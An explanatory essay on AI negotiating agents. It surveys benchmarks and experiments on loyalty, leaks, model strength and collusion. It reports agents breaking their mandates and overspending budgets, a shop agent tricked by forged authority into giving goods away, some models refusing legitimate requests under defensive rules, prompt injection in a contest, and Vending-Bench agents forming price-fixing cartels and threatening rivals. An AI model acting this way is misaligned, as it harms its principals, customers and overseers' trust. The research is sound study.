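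For the two best models, both versions of Gemma 4, stonewalling did more damage than hidden instructions, a pattern the averages don't show. It cut their faithful success from just over 80% to 56%. Stonewalled agents usually fail by accepting that the offer is final when an appeal to a supervisor would have got a better one, and they seldom break their mandate. Across all the models, agents stonewalled by an institution appealed in only 56% of cases, although they always could have. As agents get better at ignoring hidden instructions, stonewalling may become the more useful tactic against them.

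The small effect of false deadlines may not carry over to decisions without a clear numerical limit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in financial-advice scenarios in response to made-up endorsements and claims of urgency, even though it could see how much ready cash the client had. An agent told never to go below $145 can check any offer against that number, however urgent the message, but an agent choosing an investment has no such limit to check against.

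### The shop that gave away its stock

Liu's agents faced pressure for ten turns at most, while an agent at the Wall Street Journal faced it for about three weeks in November 2025. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a newsroom snack shop run by an agent called Claudius, which ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. Its instructions were to make a profit. To Vima republished the account by Joanna Stern, the Journal columnist who hosted the shop.

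The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was strict while it had only a few customers. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded the agent to hold a day of free giveaways. Another journalist then accused it of breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

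For the second version, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added another AI agent as chief executive to supervise the one running the shop. This worked for a while, and the shop refused discounts and special requests. Then a journalist produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The shop's agent told the chief executive, which accepted the news after some discussion, and everything in the shop was free again.

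False claims of authority worked twice here, although invented rules had no effect in Liu's benchmark. The difference is probably whose authority the customers invoked. An invented price cap concerns the other side's policy, so an agent can doubt it or keep bargaining. The journalists instead impersonated the agent's own principal. An agent is supposed to obey its principal, so if it can't tell who is speaking, an impostor can exploit its obedience. Adding a second agent did little to fix this, because it heard of the forged decision from the first and had no independent way to check it.

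The case is limited as evidence because the journalists were trying to break the shop, the products were snacks, and both models were old by late 2026. Anthropic said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models it gives customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its working memory. Still, ordinary software that refused any price below cost would have prevented the worst failures, regardless of what the board had decided.

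### Prompts and guards

Liu tested three remedies on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The first was a checklist of the five duties, which the agent had to fill in privately before every action. The second was a set of rules that Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, wrote for agents facing a hostile counterparty. The third was a software guard that blocked binding steps outside the mandate. The figures are percentages of all episodes, except in the last column, where they are percentages of episodes with a hidden instruction.

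| Remedy | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Unauthorised step | Revealed a secret | Obeyed a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 59 | 12 | 54 | 57 |
| Checklist | 30 | 55 | 8 | 49 | 20 |
| Li and Shi's rules | 23 | 26 | 3 | 35 | 10 |
| Software guard | 33 | 54 | 2 | 57 | 35 |

No remedy raised the rate of faithful success by more than chance could explain. The checklist seems to have helped against hidden instructions, though the untreated model's rate varied between 46% and 57% from run to run. Li and Shi's rules reduced every kind of breach but also cut the number of deals by more than half, which explains most of the drop in leaks. The guard almost eliminated unauthorised steps, as intended, but had no effect on leaks of secrets because it checked only actions, not messages.

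A principal could also keep the limit out of the agent's brief. The guard would store the $400 limit, and the brief would include only the $540 target and a warning that the guard may block a sale. The agent then couldn't state the limit, but a buyer could still learn something about it from which offers the guard allows.

### Leaking less without refusing more

Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agent handles phone disputes for customers. Li and Shi built PrincipalBench, a set of 75 situations in which an agent talks to a counterparty that probes, flatters and presses it. An agent can fail by revealing a secret, giving way, or signalling that its principal is in a hurry. It can also fail by refusing a legitimate request, such as when its principal asks for a summary of the principal's own notes. If such refusals didn't count as failures, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect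 score.

They ran 13 models on 36 of the situations, each with three different prompts, and had another model judge the results. Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, failed in less than 20% of tests. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The last three rarely leaked anything. They failed almost entirely by refusing too much, even without instructions to be careful.

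The prompt that Liu later borrowed gives the agent seven rules, including to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims it can't verify, to decline without naming what it is withholding, and to keep its public offers strictly inside the limit. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, but made little difference to the nine better models as a group. GPT-5-mini's failures rose from 44% to 76%. A model that already refuses too much will refuse even more if its instructions describe everyone as an adversary. The rules also led some agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger. Labeling each message with its sender reduced these errors from nine to three in 12 situations chosen to provoke them.

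Li and Shi also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a larger model that was following the seven rules, and its average number of failures in 108 tests fell from 47.8 to 39.2. With a different judge, it fell only from 42.6 to 41.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Further rounds of training reduced leaks but increased refusals, or did the reverse. Reinforcement learning starting from the best version increased refusals and did not reduce leaks. Li and Shi concluded that the trade-off between leaks and refusals is a structural limit that none of the methods they tried could overcome.

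Li and Shi cite a similar case from Anthropic. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents inadvertently made it less honest. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This is a different trade-off from the one Li and Shi describe, so it supports their general worry more than their specific claim.

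*Loyal Agents*, from September 2026, reports better results from training. Huang and colleagues wrote 10,298 scenarios, some about keeping secrets and some about resisting misleading evidence. In the secrecy scenarios, the agent's reward was its progress on the principal's task minus half of a leakage score. They measured leakage by having a second model play the counterparty and try to reconstruct the principal's private facts from the agent's reply. The agent could therefore mention whatever the task required, and lost reward only for what the counterparty could work out.

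| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 19% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 37% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 6% | 63% |
| Marin-8B, before | 57% | 51% |
| Marin-8B, after | 13% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 19% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, untrained | 11% | 66% |

After training, all three small models leaked far less and made more progress. Most of the improvement remained when a different model played the opponent. Leakage was about 23 percentage points higher when Huang and colleagues removed the opponent's guesswork and scored replies against a fixed list of secrets. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when an agent making a reasonable request added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. Training also helped with misleading evidence, raising Llama's share of correct decisions from 59% to 71%, compared with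 88% for Opus 4.8.

The two papers differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. A model that starts out both leaky and overcautious can improve in both respects at first and still face a trade-off later. Li and Shi's methods did produce the trade-off on Huang and colleagues' scenarios. Imitation training halved Qwen3-4B's leakage but cut its task progress from 52% to 39%.

PrincipalBench allows a fairer comparison. On that benchmark, Huang and colleagues' newer training method cut Qwen3-4B's excessive refusals from 42% of tests to 11%, while leaks fell slightly, from 12% to 10%. Li and Shi's best Qwen student, which is twice as large, refused too much in 30% of tests and leaked in 12%. Their best Llama student leaked in only 6% and refused too much in 14%, so neither it nor Huang and colleagues' model is clearly better. However, the Llama student had practised on the same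 situations, and its overall failure rate rose from 16% to 27% on new ones. These results cast doubt on a fixed structural limit, but they don't show that an agent can avoid both failures entirely.

Huang and colleagues scored one reply at a time, and neither team measured the principal's final price. An agent could pass both tests and still reveal its limit through a series of offers. For example, a seller's agent that has learned never to disclose its $400 minimum may still lower its price in even steps and stop at $400.

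## When one side has the better agent

An agent that keeps every secret and resists every trick can still get a poor price if the other side's agent bargains better. Suppose Ana and Ben each sell a bicycle like the one in the opening example, and each agent accepts $510 from a buyer who would have paid $600. Ana's agent was disloyal, because it stopped haggling early so that the marketplace that runs it could earn a fee from the buyer. Ben's agent was loyal and tried its best, but its opponent was more skilful.

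Ben needs a stronger model or a better brief, but Ana needs another provider, since a stronger model run by the same marketplace might only make the favouritism harder to detect.

A seller who gets a low price can't tell from the price alone whether their agent was outmatched or disloyal. A transcript would expose an agent that told the buyer the seller's $400 limit, but an agent can also favour a buyer by conceding an extra $10 a round, which looks like poor judgement. A firm with a thousand sales can compare results across them. An outmatched agent should do badly against all skilful counterparties, while a disloyal one should do badly where somebody else profits, for instance in sales to dealers who pay the marketplace. Even that pattern isn't proof, because those dealers may also have the best agents.

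The model's contribution is easier to measure because researchers can give different models the same goods and instructions, as Anthropic did in Project Deal.

### Four versions of one market

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget, paid afterward as a gift card adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Each employee gave an interview, which became the brief for their agent. The agents traded on the company's Slack, where software called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents never consulted their humans once trading began, so the escalation rate was zero. Anthropic said it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.

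The company ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, belongings and briefs. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the copies differed or which one would count until they had answered a survey. The copy that counted was all-Opus, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

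In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average across all four markets was under six deals per person, counting both purchases and sales. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Opus also got better prices. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Haiku opened at $40 and came down, while Opus opened at $60 and let interested buyers bid the price up. The price gaps in these two examples are about ten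 times the average.

### Separating the model from the goods

A simple comparison of average prices could mislead. Chance might have given Opus to the people with snowboards and Haiku to the people with ping-pong balls, and with only 69 participants such an imbalance is quite possible. Anthropic therefore compared each item with itself, using a method called fixed effects. In simplified form, its estimate was

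price = item + run + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B* + chance.

*S* is 1 if Opus represented the seller and 0 if Haiku did, and *B* is defined the same way for the buyer. The "item" term is a separate number for each item that accounts for whatever stays the same across markets, such as its quality and its owner's asking price. The "run" term accounts for differences between the four markets. This leaves the change in an item's price when a different model represents its seller or buyer. The estimate used all 782 deals, but only the 161 items that sold at least twice allow this comparison.

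For an item that would fetch $20 between two Haiku agents, the formula gives these prices:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

If only one side upgrades its agent, it gains money at the other side's expense, but if both sides upgrade, the price barely changes. Much of the benefit of a better model therefore comes from having a better one than the other side.

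Even with fixed effects, the deals were not random. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found keener buyers, in which case $2.68 would overstate their skill at haggling, though finding keen buyers is also part of a selling agent's job. The agents also competed for the same goods. If an Opus agent buys the only snowboard, a Haiku agent can't, so the advantage of two deals might shrink or disappear if everyone used Opus.

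The sizes of these gains are also uncertain. The published significance levels imply a 95% range of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's gain and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and both models came from the same developer. Project Deal is good evidence that a better model can win better prices even in a friendly market, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be for a car buyer or a supplier.

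### What the losing side noticed

In the survey, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants also ranked the four bundles their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but cautioned that it hadn't designed the experiment to study this closely.

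The caution is justified because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the ranking could easily have missed a real preference. Preferring the Haiku bundle was also not necessarily a mistake, since someone may reasonably care more about getting the right book than about saving $2.45 on it. An average fairness score near 4 could also result from averaging deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

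Still, these participants had more information than an ordinary principal would. They had seen the results of all four markets before they filled in the survey, so the owner of the folding bike could compare $65 with $38. An ordinary seller sees only one price. A provider could therefore quietly move its customers to a cheaper model to save money, and most of them probably couldn't tell from their deals.

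### Phones, cars and houses

The gap between Opus and Haiku was fairly modest. Zhu and colleagues had compared a wider range of models in 2025, from GPT-3.5 to o3, in their simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, across 50 products. The buyer always opened the negotiation, with one of five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and the seller's wholesale cost, the wholesale cost, or 80% of that cost. At the lowest budget, no price satisfies both agents' instructions, so two faithful agents should not make a deal.

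OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded the least as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest in both roles. But o3 closed fewer sales than average. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it got decent prices and closed a good share of its sales. In a separate test with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

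The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

To estimate how much money people lose by using a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and looked at 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more than R1 paid when it bought from itself, while sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less.

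Stanford HAI and the paper itself both describe the 14% as lost profit, but the underlying figures are payments. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a dealer buys a bicycle for $400 and would normally resell it for $500, a price 14% lower is $430, which cuts the profit from $100 to $30. The dollar averages also mostly reflect expensive houses, so they are a poor guide to phone sales.

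Some agents broke their instructions outright. The table gives rates for six of the nine models, in percent.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 7.9 |

The worst bargainers were also the least likely to follow instructions, but among the other models, better bargainers weren't consistently more obedient. The best bargainer, o3, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. The breaches happened when the budget was tight. Stanford HAI gives the example of an agent told to spend $500 on an iPhone that listed for $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900, which was $400 more than the buyer had authorised.

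With the largest budget, several models paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget early and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price near that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this. These purchases were within budget, so the agent didn't exceed its authority, but it gave away confidential information and didn't object to an obviously bad price. A stronger counterparty makes such failures more expensive but doesn't cause them.

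Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents settling as soon as the price is within budget. Some of the gap probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

### When everyone has the same model

A better agent doesn't have to run on a better model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe a competition run from MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent met every other in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. (A later count, which Liang and Xu cite, is 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.)

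The researchers had GPT-4.5 score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side. Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, they also earned more points overall. But in the deals they reached, warm agents got less than cold ones, and dominant agents got more.

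Whether warmth makes an agent better depends on how much the seller loses when a negotiation fails. Suppose a warm agent sells a bicycle 90% of the time, with an average surplus of $110 per sale, and a dominant agent sells it 60% of the time, with an average surplus of $150. The warm agent earns an average of $99 per attempt and the dominant one $90. A seller with plenty of other buyers might still prefer the dominant agent, because that seller loses little when a negotiation fails.

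These results seem to contradict Project Deal, where requests for aggressive bargaining made no detectable difference. But the competitors had days to practise in a test environment and prizes to win, whereas Project Deal's briefs came from interviews of less than ten minutes. A study of 120,000 negotiations can also detect effects that would be missed in a study of 782 deals. But Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may have differed in other ways. Some competitors also did well by using prompt injection, which wins money without better bargaining.

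Negotiators can also reach similar totals by bargaining in different ways. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, when they gave people and machines the same trading game. Three players each held ten chips of two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first to the second creates 70 cents of surplus. Each player could propose three trades.

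The researchers recruited 216 people and repeated their games with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a statistical agent built for this game. The statistical agent estimated the other players' private values with Bayes' rule and proposed whatever trade had the highest expected gain. With three colours, people got 59% of the highest possible total surplus and GPT-4o got 62%. The statistical agents got 74% to 80% across the versions of the game, and Gemini got 42% to 45%.

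People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed trades that would gain them little or lose them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The statistical agents asked for more than they offered, and their counterparts often refused.

Groups of GPT-4o players earned as much in total as groups of humans, but they played only with others as generous as themselves. Qian and colleagues warn that a harder bargainer could exploit this generosity, which is plausible, but they never had different kinds of players negotiate with each other. Their result measures how much three similar players earn together, and can't show who would win if a person's agent negotiated with a statistical one. The language models dated from May 2024, and the statistical agent had the advantage of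 knowing the exact rules the experimenters used to draw the chip values.

### Whether the stronger model always wins

Anthropic's result suggests using the strongest model available. Liang and Xu found that this works among one company's models but not reliably across companies. When GPT-5.2 sold to a copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer, that fell to 35.2%. Swapping the two models' roles changed the split by about 17 points, which implies that GPT-5.2 got roughly 52% as the buyer. As in Zhu's experiment, a weak seller lost more than a weak buyer.

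This order did not hold across companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Yet Qwen3-Max did very well on the study's other measure, achieving 98.7% of the total profit available, ignoring the cost of delay, when it negotiated with itself. It was good at finding profitable contracts but poor at keeping the profit as a seller. A principal who chose it from a general ranking of models would not have expected this weakness.

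These were recent models, but not the strongest of December 2026. In Anthropic's Project Swap, published in September 2026, the model likewise mattered more than the instructions. The size of the gap between today's best and cheapest agents is harder to judge. Tests with GPT-3.5 and small Qwen2.5 models make it look too large, because few people would now entrust a house purchase to those models. GPT-5.5's near-perfect score in Hua and colleagues' version of the marketplace doesn't settle the question either, because two excellent agents negotiating with each other can't both take nearly all the surplus.

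### Whether better agents will widen inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as the differences in power and outcomes that may result from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. It argues that this divide differs from earlier technological ones because people can delegate complex tasks to agents at scale, and the agents can compete directly with one another. A person with a weak negotiating agent may lose money to someone with a strong one, rather than just work more slowly, as they would with a slow computer.

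Better agents can widen economic inequality through bargaining only if stronger agents win at the expense of weaker ones, poorer people have the weaker agents, and the prices that matter are open to negotiation. Poorer people end up worse off, and not just further behind, only if their losses also exceed what they gain from having an agent at all.

The experiments support the claim that stronger agents usually win, at least within one company's range. The losses look smaller for buyers than for sellers, which is mildly reassuring for shoppers but less so for people selling their labour, or for the small suppliers that Stanford HAI expects to face the automated purchasing systems of very large companies. Zhu found that agents with generous budgets bargained less hard, a disadvantage that would tend to fall on richer people. But the agents broke tight budgets more often, and overspending hurts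 most when the principal has nothing in reserve.

Poorer people won't necessarily have worse agents. A good human lawyer is expensive because their time is scarce, but a provider can sell the same model to everybody. A weak buyer in Zhu's experiment lost 2%, which would be $400 on a $20,000 car. If the best public model costs a few dollars for an afternoon's haggling, almost anyone who can buy the car can also afford the model. On a $12 item, though, even a small fee could cancel out the gain from using a better agent.

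Cheap access to better agents only helps people who know they need one, and Project Deal suggests that many wouldn't notice that their agent was worse. Firms can also have records of thousands of past negotiations, and models trained on them, that no subscription includes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed how much a model with such training can take from an untrained opponent. Zhu and colleagues imagine consumers with small models on their phones facing merchants with large models in the cloud. Falling prices would close that gap in model size more easily than they would give consumers the merchants' data.

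Many prices aren't negotiable. A supermarket charges everyone the same for milk, so an agent that haggles badly costs its user nothing there. But wages, rents, cars and houses are often negotiable, and they make up a large part of most people's finances. How far fixed prices protect users depends on how agent markets develop. Bansal and colleagues describe several possibilities, including markets where only one side has agents, closed platforms whose owners control how agents interact, and open markets where both sides' agents trade freely. Bargaining matters most in open markets. Cheap agents could also make it worthwhile for shops to haggle over goods that now have a fixed price. A listed price did not protect Zhu's buyers once they had revealed a budget above it.

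The best reply to the inequality argument is that even a weak agent can make trades that would otherwise not happen. Suppose someone would never get round to selling a bicycle that is worth $400 to them. A weak agent sells it for $450, and a strong one would have got $570. The owner is $50 better off than with no agent and $120 worse off than with the strong one. If richer people have the strong agents, the gap between rich and poor grows even though the poorer seller gained. Most of Project Deal's volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such an agent, which suggests that they thought the trades worth having. Better models can also increase the total profit. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the three companies' strongest models achieved 98.9% of the available profit on average, compared with 91.0% for their weakest.

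Neither Project Deal nor Zhu's experiment had a comparison group of people bargaining for themselves, so they can't show how much a weak agent improves on having no agent. The reply also fails for deals that would happen anyway. A tenant who has to live somewhere may pay more rent if a landlord who disliked haggling starts using an agent. The inequality argument is therefore most convincing for large, unavoidable and negotiable deals with a firm that has trained its own agent, and weak for groceries or small secondhand purchases.

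*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the concern but questions whether it is worse than existing inequalities, and argues that personal agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. It mentions two remedies that others have proposed. One is a basic agent service for everyone, which would help most when people don't know that a better agent exists. The other is a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. This would be difficult, because a credential based on general capability would have matched Qwen3-Max, as a seller, with buyers that took most of the surplus. Credentials also wouldn't help a patient disputing a hospital bill, who can't look for a hospital with a weaker agent.

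Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. In an auction like the telephone example from *Rules of Encounter*, honest bidding is the best strategy, so a carrier gains nothing from a cleverer agent. This works when several rivals want the same contract, but it would hardly help the patient, who has only one hospital to bargain with.

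## Collusion between negotiating agents

An auction protects the customer only if the bidders compete. In the telephone example, the winning carrier receives the second-lowest bid, which is 20 cents a minute. If the carriers' agents agree that nobody will bid below 30 cents, the second-lowest bid is at least 30 cents and the customer pays at least 50% more. Each agent has still done well for its own principal.

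Agents collude when they coordinate instead of bargaining independently, at the expense of someone who didn't agree to it. They may agree in words, or each may learn to expect and match what the other does, which economists call tacit collusion. Sellers' agents can form a cartel that keeps prices high and harms buyers, and buyers' agents can likewise hold prices down. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can also make a side deal that suits the agents but costs one of their principals money. Agents that run on the same model can converge on the same terms without any agreement, because they reason alike. This isn't really collusion, but it harms buyers just as much if the shared price is high.

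### A faithful agent in a cartel

Agents can form a cartel without being disloyal to their principals, whereas a side deal is disloyal by definition. Suppose two shops sell identical refurbished bicycles, and their agents agree to charge $600. If a shop's owner wanted this agreement and the agent reports it honestly, the agent has represented the owner faithfully, even though price fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States.

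If a shop owner wrote only "maximise profit", an agent that joins a cartel has probably exceeded its authority, just as an instruction to get a good price doesn't permit fraud. But the agent owes its duty of loyalty to the owner, who gains from the cartel. The shops' customers lose, and they have to rely on competition law for protection.

### Why a high price can last

Each bicycle costs the shops $400. Ten buyers come each week, each willing to pay up to $600. They all buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Competition should push the price down towards $400. If both shops charge $600 instead, each sells five bicycles and makes a $1,000 profit a week.

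Either shop could charge $599, sell all ten and earn $1,990. What may stop it is the other shop's response. Suppose the other shop would answer by charging $400 from then on, which leaves both with no profit. Let δ be the discount factor, here the value today of a dollar earned next week, including the chance that the two shops will no longer be competing by then. Charging $600 forever is worth 1,000/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 1,990 once. The high price can last if

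1,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,990, or δ ≥ 0.50 approximately.

More generally, if each shop earns *C* a week by cooperating, *D* in the week it undercuts and *P* in each week of punishment, the condition is

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

The punishment can be temporary. With δ at 0.9, a shop that undercuts gains $990, but a two-week price war then costs it $900 + $810 = $1,710 in today's money. A one-week war would cost it only $900, which isn't quite enough to deter it.

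More sellers make cooperation harder, because each earns less from the high price and can win more customers by undercutting it. The minimum δ for cooperation rises to about 0.66 with three sellers and 0.87 with eight.

Secrecy also makes collusion harder, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1964. If the other shop takes *k* weeks to notice the lower price, the shop that cut it earns $1,990 a week until then, and the condition becomes approximately δ^*k* ≥ 0.50. With δ at 0.9, the shops can sustain the high price if noticing a cut takes six weeks, but not if it takes seven. Agents that haggle privately can hide discounts that would be obvious on a price tag, so negotiated prices should be harder for a cartel to police than posted ones.

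The condition shows only that the shops can sustain a price of $600. They could sustain $550 in the same way, or they could compete. They still have to settle on a price, which is easy if their agents can talk.

### Early experiments with pricing software

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such strategies by themselves. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given the prices both sellers had just charged. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another, and updated the table afterwards. The programs' only reward was their own profit. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

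Two such programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made over competition. To check that this was collusion and not just poor learning, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other had learned to punish this by cutting its own price, and then both gradually returned to the high price. In the main set-up, the share of the extra profit they earned fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

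The older programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions the long training time as a practical barrier to using these programs, along with the risk that competitors could exploit them. A language model doesn't need those rounds because its general training already covers price wars.

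In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and profits, along with notes they had written themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They soon charged well above the competitive price. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt reminded agents that undercutting usually increases sales.

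Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with persistent memory came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages. In the bicycle example, one shop would sell only children's bicycles and the other only adults', so each could raise its prices without being undercut by the other.

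### Price floors by the third round

In an August 2026 study of multiagent systems, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round three, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

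Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. By the theory above, tacit collusion should be easiest here, since a public board exposes any price cut at once. But identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge identical prices, just above cost. Anthropic calls the result collusion, but its account doesn't report price levels or profits for the game, name the model, or quote the instructions. The explicit floors are therefore much clearer evidence than the matching prices.

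### The vending machine cartels

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the newsroom snack shop, has published more detailed results. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year, then scores it on the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, and they know that their rivals are AI agents but not which models. They can also report a rival to the management. The agents are told to make money, and nobody tells them to collude.

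Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena early in 2026, as Futurism reported. Its successor, Opus 4.8, did so less often, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which the model agreed with its rivals to raise the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". Opus 4.8 also made the threat that the theory predicts. It asked a rival that had cut its prices to restore them, and warned that the rival would run out of money first in a price war.

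The three later line-ups behaved very differently from one another.

| Models in the Arena | Reported | Games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 4 | None |

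Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that, in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

Many of the agreements didn't last. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, but customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest drink. If all the customers of three machines had moved to Sol's, its profit would have nearly tripled. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and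 one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A known end date also gives agents a reason to cheat, because nobody can punish a price cut on the last day of the year, so a cartel might last longer in a business with no end date.

It isn't clear that collusion helped the models that tried it. GPT-5.5 stayed out of the cartels and, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, won its round by charging less. Fable 5 finished behind both its rivals. But these comparisons don't separate a model's willingness to collude from its skill at running a shop, and Andon Labs didn't report a version with the same models and no email.

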